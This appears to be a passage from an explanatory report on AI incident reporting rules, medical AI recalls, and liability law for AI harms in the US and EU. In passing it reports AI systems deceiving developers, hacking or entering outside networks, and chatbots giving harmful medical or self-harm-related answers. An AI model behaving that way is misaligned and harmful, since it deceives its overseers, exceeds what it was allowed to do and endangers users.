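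| NHTSA order | Crash with a death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck; for driverless systems, also a tow-away or certain property damage | 5 days; monthly for property damage only | NHTSA | Most of each report, updated monthly | Current version June 2025 |
| FDA device reports | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days for manufacturers; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Searchable database with redactions | 1984 |
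| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | New York's Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | January 2027 |

The state laws' thresholds are so high that they exclude most known incidents. Under California's SB 53, a break-in that hurts nobody and costs less than $1 billion counts only if the model also deceived its developer. The law did not cover a hack by an OpenAI model (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake.

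Outsiders will also learn little about incidents that qualify for reporting. SB 53 exempts individual reports from California's public records law (text published by Counsel Stack), and the yearly summary will be anonymised (CalMatters, 2025). A hospital choosing between two chatbots could read that a serious incident had happened without learning which model was involved.

NHTSA publishes far more, including the company's name and the vehicle's model. But a company can ask it to withhold the written description of the crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for. Without these, a reader may know that a car hit a cyclist but not why.

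### How soon AI medical devices are recalled

Recalls suggest how long faults in medical AI can go undetected. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%). Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorisation, and a quarter took more than 1,092 days (about three years). The share recalled will probably rise, because some devices had been on sale for only a few months when the study ended.

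An earlier study by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. The two studies' totals may differ because they matched recalls to devices differently.

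Early recalls could mean that the FDA authorises AI devices on too little evidence. Ren and colleagues concluded that devices with no information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled, but their figures only weakly support this. The estimated recall rate for such devices was 39% higher than for those with published studies, with a plausible range from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high. Early recalls could also mean that manufacturers find software faults quickly. Some recalls of AI devices don't involve the AI, since a battery or a label can also be at fault.

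### Harm that nobody traces to the AI

In 2021, the company Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, its navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Between the change and November 2025, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to an artery.

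These figures don't show that the AI caused the injuries. The FDA warns that its reports often lack detail, may describe the same event twice and cannot establish a cause by themselves. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury.

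As in TruDi's case, reports about other AI devices may not show whether the AI was at fault. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but only 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others probably had nothing to do with AI, but some may have involved an AI error that the person reporting could not recognise. A surgeon who sees an instrument shown in the wrong place on a screen cannot tell whether a sensor, the original software or the new algorithm caused the error.

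Even with access to a device's data, a manufacturer may struggle to convince outsiders of its explanation. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. After reviewing the reports, Medtronic concluded that its device had missed only one such event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems, but would not fully explain each case.

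Tracing a cause requires a record of the software version, the input, the output and what the user did next, as well as people who can interpret that record. FDA insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's unit that assessed such products left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The government says it is recruiting more.

### Counts without usage figures

The TruDi reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25 a year. The FDA's reports do not include the number of operations, so it is unclear whether the number of reports per operation also rose. That rate could have risen about ninefold if surgeons used the system as often after 2021 as before, or hardly changed if they used it nine times as often.

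NHTSA's crash data have the same gap, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 50 crashes and another reports 20. If the first company's vehicles drove 10 million miles and the second's drove 1 million, the second company's crash rate is four times as high. Waymo's crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage.

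Crash counts also depend on how much a company can find out about crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The maker of a privately owned car with driver assistance may never learn that the car crashed or that the system was on at the time.

In spring 2026, several organisations asked NHTSA to change the order. The agency declined to collect mileage, explaining in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is an early-warning system, not designed for comparing companies. That is reasonable for defect investigators, who can request mileage later for a particular case, but it leaves passengers and city governments without the figures they need to compare companies. One mileage figure per company each month would add little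 to the 19,208 hours that the agency expects companies to spend on reporting each year.

### Incident databases and outside researchers

Voluntary databases collect events that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, accepts submissions from anyone, and editors review them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news stories. Both are public and cover many kinds of AI products, including chatbots and robots, so a developer can look up how similar products have failed.

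Incident databases mostly record what journalists choose to cover. A strange answer from a famous chatbot may get dozens of articles, while a wrongly refused loan gets none. A rising count of incidents can therefore reflect growing media interest as well as growing harm. Automatic sorting also introduces mistakes. The OECD's entry *AI-Powered Robot Performs First Autonomous Surgery on Patient Model* (2025) is labelled "AI hazard", although the event does not meet the criteria for one, according to the accompanying explanation. The robot had operated successfully on animal organs and hurt nobody.

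Outside researchers can calculate an error rate because they choose the cases and know how many they checked. The University of Michigan's study of Epic's sepsis model found that the model missed cases of sepsis. Counting complaints probably wouldn't have revealed this, since doctors rarely report alerts they didn't receive. Such studies are slow, though, and cover few products. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's model when the results came out. Researchers and journalists also tend to test products they suspect are faulty, which is a good way to find problems but tends to exaggerate how common they are.

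### Do reporting duties punish the candid?

Companies that look hardest for problems have the most to report, so they can face more scrutiny than companies that don't look. Anthropic had to answer questions from the European Commission after it searched its own records and published what its models had done on outside systems. Penalties for failing to report only partly solve this problem, because a regulator must first discover the unreported event. NHTSA checks companies' reports against police records, news stories and customers' complaints, but this is much harder to do for an AI agent that leaves traces only in its developer's logs.

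Aviation faced this problem after a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

In 1976 the United States opened a confidential system for pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report aviation safety problems. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who send them. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports for the whole industry. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but not if the report involves a crime or an accident. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often safety problems occur.

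The state AI laws have copied the confidentiality without the features that make it useful. They keep individual reports from the public, so other developers cannot learn from them. But New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's Attorney General, who can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties are for breaches such as failing to report or ignoring the company's own safety policy, not for the incident itself, but a frank report could reveal such a breach.

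A voluntary system like NASA's would suit near misses, such as an agent that tried and failed to enter an outside network. NHTSA has refused to require reports of near misses because of the work involved, but that objection wouldn't apply to voluntary reports. Such a system would be a poor substitute for public reports of injuries, which patients and customers need to judge a product. Aviation also keeps the two separate. Airlines must report accidents, and federal investigators publish their findings.

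## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

Someone injured by an AI system can usually claim compensation from the developer for negligence or under strict product liability. Negligence requires proof that the developer was careless, while strict product liability requires proof that the product was defective, however careful the developer was.

### One injury, two claims

Suppose the hospital's AI scan reader fails to flag a patient's tumour, and a busy radiologist signs off the scan as clear. A year later, the cancer has spread, and the patient's lost earnings and care costs total €400,000.

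To win in negligence, the patient must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the loss. The duty is usually the easy part, because any developer can foresee that missed tumours hurt patients. The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

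where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the injury it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose more training scans of small tumours would have cost the developer €300,000 and prevented two injuries like this one. The expected saving was €800,000, so leaving the scans out was careless. If they had only an even chance of preventing one injury, the expected saving was €200,000 and the developer acted reasonably. The patient needs the developer's internal records to make this calculation.

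A claim can fail on causation even if the developer was careless. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor had wrongly told a patient that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treatment cut the patient's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even without the delay.

In a strict liability claim, the patient must prove a defect rather than carelessness. This is still hard, because no scan reader finds every tumour, so one miss does not prove a defect.

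| | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| What the patient must prove | Carelessness, causation and loss | A defect, causation and loss |
| Effect of careful development | Usually defeats the claim | No defence by itself |
| What the developer can answer | It tested properly; the precaution cost too much; the radiologist caused the harm | The product was as safe as people could expect; the hospital misused it; nobody could have discovered the defect |
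| Possible defendants | Anyone careless, including the hospital | Mainly the manufacturer or importer |

If the developer and the radiologist are both to blame, many legal systems let the patient recover full compensation from either. The two then divide the cost between themselves.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces strict liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, which left out products released that day, until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it. Software released earlier stays under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies it.

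Article 4 defines software as a product, and the preamble adds that this applies whether the software runs on the hospital's computer or in the cloud. Article 2 exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

The preamble also states that information is not a product, which leaves some doubt about whether the directive covers chatbots' answers. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a reader who had a toxic skin reaction after following advice in an Austrian newspaper column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The column should have said two to five minutes. The court held, under the old directive, that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is also only information. The injured user would answer that software produced the dose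 and that software now counts as a product.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, the product's ability to keep learning, and any recall. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, as when one AI tool finds 90% of tumours on scans and another finds 95%.

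### Help with proof

Article 9 lets the court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a developer may have to compile its records into an understandable form instead of handing over thousands of raw files.

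Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could support the presumption about broken safety rules, but patients cannot yet rely on them because the requirements have been postponed. Medical device law already applies.

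When the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, Article 10 also lets the patient show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This helps most in countries such as Germany, where a judge must normally be convinced that a fact is true, and less in Ireland, where a claimant already has to show only that it is more likely than not. The developer can rebut every presumption under Article 10.

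### Updates and defences

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. So if an update makes the scan reader worse at finding small tumours, its developer is responsible for the defect. Under Article 8, a hospital that substantially modifies the system without the developer's involvement and puts it into service can count as the manufacturer.

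Developers can still avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Article 18 lets member states depart from this rule. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defence and Germany will mostly keep it. The defence should rarely succeed when an AI system has a known type of weakness, such as poor performance on unfamiliar scanners, because the developer could have tested for it.

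### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and Article 6 limits claims to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of non-professional data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used exclusively for work.

According to the directive's preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not create a claim by themselves. Someone wrongly rejected by CV-sorting software, or wrongly accused of fraud by a benefits system, would therefore usually need to rely on another law. The directive mainly helps victims of faulty medical software and vehicles.

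The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over carelessness. It would have given them access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The product liability directive depends on national laws, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. By August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands the furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline would have to sue under existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as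 far as they can.

### Two rulings on wrong answers

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline had been negligent. Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "remarkable". The tribunal also saw no reason why Moffatt, the customer, should have checked one part of the airline's website against another. It ordered Air Canada, the deployer, rather than the chatbot's developer, to pay about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other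 courts.

On 28 May 2026, a court in Munich held Google responsible for false statements its AI generated about a publisher. The publisher and its subsidiary had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. When asked about the publisher and the word "scam", the feature answered "yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and dubious business practices, because it had mixed the publisher up with other companies.

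Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so the limited liability of search engines should apply. The regional court disagreed (LG München I, 2026) because the summary had its own wording and structure, gave advice, and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, and because Google could check it against those pages. The court also pointed out that if Google were not liable, the publisher would have nobody to sue over the invented claims, since no website had made them.

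Google also argued that users know they should check AI text. The court answered that a publication can be liable for a false headline even if readers could learn the truth by reading on. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Both answers are convincing, because Google offers the feature to save people that work.

The ruling is an interim injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. It awards no damages, so it does not establish a general duty to pay for false answers. The publisher had also warned Google beforehand, so the court did not have to decide whether Google is responsible for false answers before anyone complains. Google said it would appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

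A regional court in Aachen followed the Munich court on 24 September. Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had twice declined to correct it. According to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, the court observed that Google's own AI would have identified the statements as false if Google had given it the doctor's objections.

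A Berlin court reached a different result in June, in a trademark case about AI summaries that listed cheaper alternatives to branded perfumes. It did not treat the summaries as Google's own advertising. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that the Berlin summaries largely repeated the search results, whereas the Munich summary contained made-up claims. On this reading, a company is more responsible when its AI adds something new, which is also when hallucinations are most likely.

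### Is a chatbot a product?

American courts must first decide whether strict product liability applies to chatbots. In 1991 a federal appeals court heard the case of two people who needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and eating poisonous ones. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court accepted that an aeronautical chart can be a product, because pilots use it like a compass, and suggested that faulty software might be one too. A chatbot has some similarities to both the encyclopedia and the compass.

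If the law treats an AI system as a product, victims usually allege a design defect, meaning that the company's design makes every copy unsafe. In California, a victim can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the victim can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design.

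The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

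Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and several similar ones. The terms are confidential. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges can disagree with it.

*Raine v. OpenAI* may provide a fuller answer. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI released it without adequate safeguards. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also want ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm automatically, which could serve as evidence of a safer design. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use.

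A California judge coordinated *Raine* with related suits in February 2026. There were 33 of these suits by 1 December, and the families were still pursuing them (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). A federal judge has refused to pause a separate strict liability suit against OpenAI (Daily Journal, 2026), so state and federal courts could reach different conclusions.

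Two newer suits concern medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medicine before she died (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

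Under the distinction in *Garcia*, these claims are harder to bring as product liability than claims about age checks. A false medical statement looks like content, like the text of the mushroom book. A victim would do better to point to a missing safeguard, such as a failure to direct users with dangerous symptoms to a doctor. The distinction is somewhat artificial for a language model, because its developer influences the content of its answers through training as well as through separate safeguards.

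### Proposed liability laws

Legislators could settle some of these questions. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's comparison of the pending bills. This would help a company whose network an AI agent broke into during a test, because the company never agreed to use the agent. It is less clear whether a wrong answer to the developer's own customer would count as an action against a third party.

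Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a broader rule in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Developers would be strictly liable for harm caused by systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous. Developers of weaker or narrower systems would generally pay only if they were at fault. This gives companies a reason to build narrower tools, but the lighter rule would also cover systems that read medical scans, whose mistakes can kill.

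Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would fail under this law too.

### Does strict liability make developers safer or only slower?

Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care pays nothing for the injuries its product still causes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that this gives companies too little reason to consider how widely they sell a risky product. Strict liability makes them count those injuries as a cost. It also encourages precautions that a court would struggle to assess, such as an unusual training method. Product liability law achieves this only partly, because the victim must still prove a defect.

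Liability gives a company less incentive to take precautions when the possible damage exceeds its assets. Suppose a precaution costs $800 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution is worth buying because it saves society $1 billion on average. But a company with $5 billion in assets could lose no more than that, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $50 million. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover such large and unfamiliar risks. For disasters on this scale, rules that apply before release are more reliable than liability.

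Evidence from other industries partly supports the worry about delay. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers with higher liability costs spent more on product research up to a point, and less when those costs became very high. Galasso and Luo found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after suppliers of the plastics used in them faced a surge of liability risk around 1990. Innovation fell because the suppliers earned little from implant makers and risked large losses, so they refused to sell to them. A company that supplies a general-purpose model could similarly refuse medical customers.

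These studies measured research and patents, not injuries, so they cannot show whether the public lost good products or dangerous ones. They suggest that who pays matters as much as how strict the rule is. A liability law could protect component suppliers that had no part in a product's design while leaving its manufacturer fully liable.

### Should meeting a standard be a defence?

Companies argue that a developer who follows an official standard should not have to pay just because a court later prefers a different method. A firm defence would make costs predictable and give developers a strong reason to follow the standard.

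Courts have long been wary of the argument that a company was careful enough because it followed its industry's usual practice. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Few tug owners supplied radios, but in 1932 Learned Hand's court held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

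Under the EU directive, courts consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, but following a voluntary standard does not by itself excuse a developer. Compliance is a defence under Article 11 only when a legal requirement itself caused the defect. US law gives the makers of some medical devices more protection. Since *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), full FDA approval has blocked many claims under state law. In 1996, however, the Supreme Court refused similar protection to the maker of a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, which most AI devices use.

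Making compliance with a standard a complete defence would be especially hard to justify for AI. Europe's unfinished accuracy standard will probably set no minimum level of accuracy, so a developer could follow it and still sell an inaccurate system. Courts should treat compliance as evidence of care, and give it more weight when the standard sets a demanding numerical threshold and an independent body has checked the result.

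### Errors within an accepted rate

If a regulator authorises the scan reader knowing that it misses 10% of tumours, the developer can argue that a single miss is not a defect, because patients are entitled to expect it to find only 90% of them. That argument fails if the system misses more than 10% in use. In 2015 the EU's highest court held that when a group of pacemakers has a significantly higher risk of failure than normal, a court may treat every pacemaker in the group as defective without proof that the particular device is faulty.

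A patient must still prove that the defect caused the injury, which is difficult with statistical errors. If the accepted miss rate is 10% and the system misses 30% of tumours, 20 of every 30 misses are above the accepted rate, so there is a 67% chance that the patient's miss was one of them. If the system misses 15%, the chance is 33%. Where a court requires proof on the balance of probabilities and has no other evidence, the patient can therefore win only if the true rate is more than double the accepted one, so a developer could exceed the accepted rate by half and owe no compensation.

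Making developers pay for every miss, on the grounds that they profit from a system everyone knows will injure some patients, could favour more dangerous alternatives. Suppose missed tumours injure 50 patients per 100,000 scans when radiologists work with AI and 80 when they work alone, and each injury costs €400,000. If the developer pays for all 50 injuries, the cost is €200 per scan. If radiologists working alone pay only for injuries caused by carelessness, and those are a quarter of the total, the cost is €80 per scan. A hospital could then save €120 per scan by using radiologists alone, although this would injure 30 more patients per 100,000 scans.

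A compensation fund could avoid this by covering both methods. Each scan would carry a charge based on the method's injury record, here €200 with AI and €320 without it. Injured patients would not have to prove a defect or carelessness. The United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries in a similar way since 1988, using a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a driverless car pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. The drawback of a fund is that somebody would have to measure each product's injury rate, because a flat charge would remove the reward for being safer.

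With such a fund, it would be fair to excuse a developer from further liability for errors within a rate that a public authority has set. The developer should remain liable if it chose the rate itself, as the AI Act often allows, if the errors came from a known fault it could have cheaply repaired, or if the average rate hides a much higher one for one group of patients.
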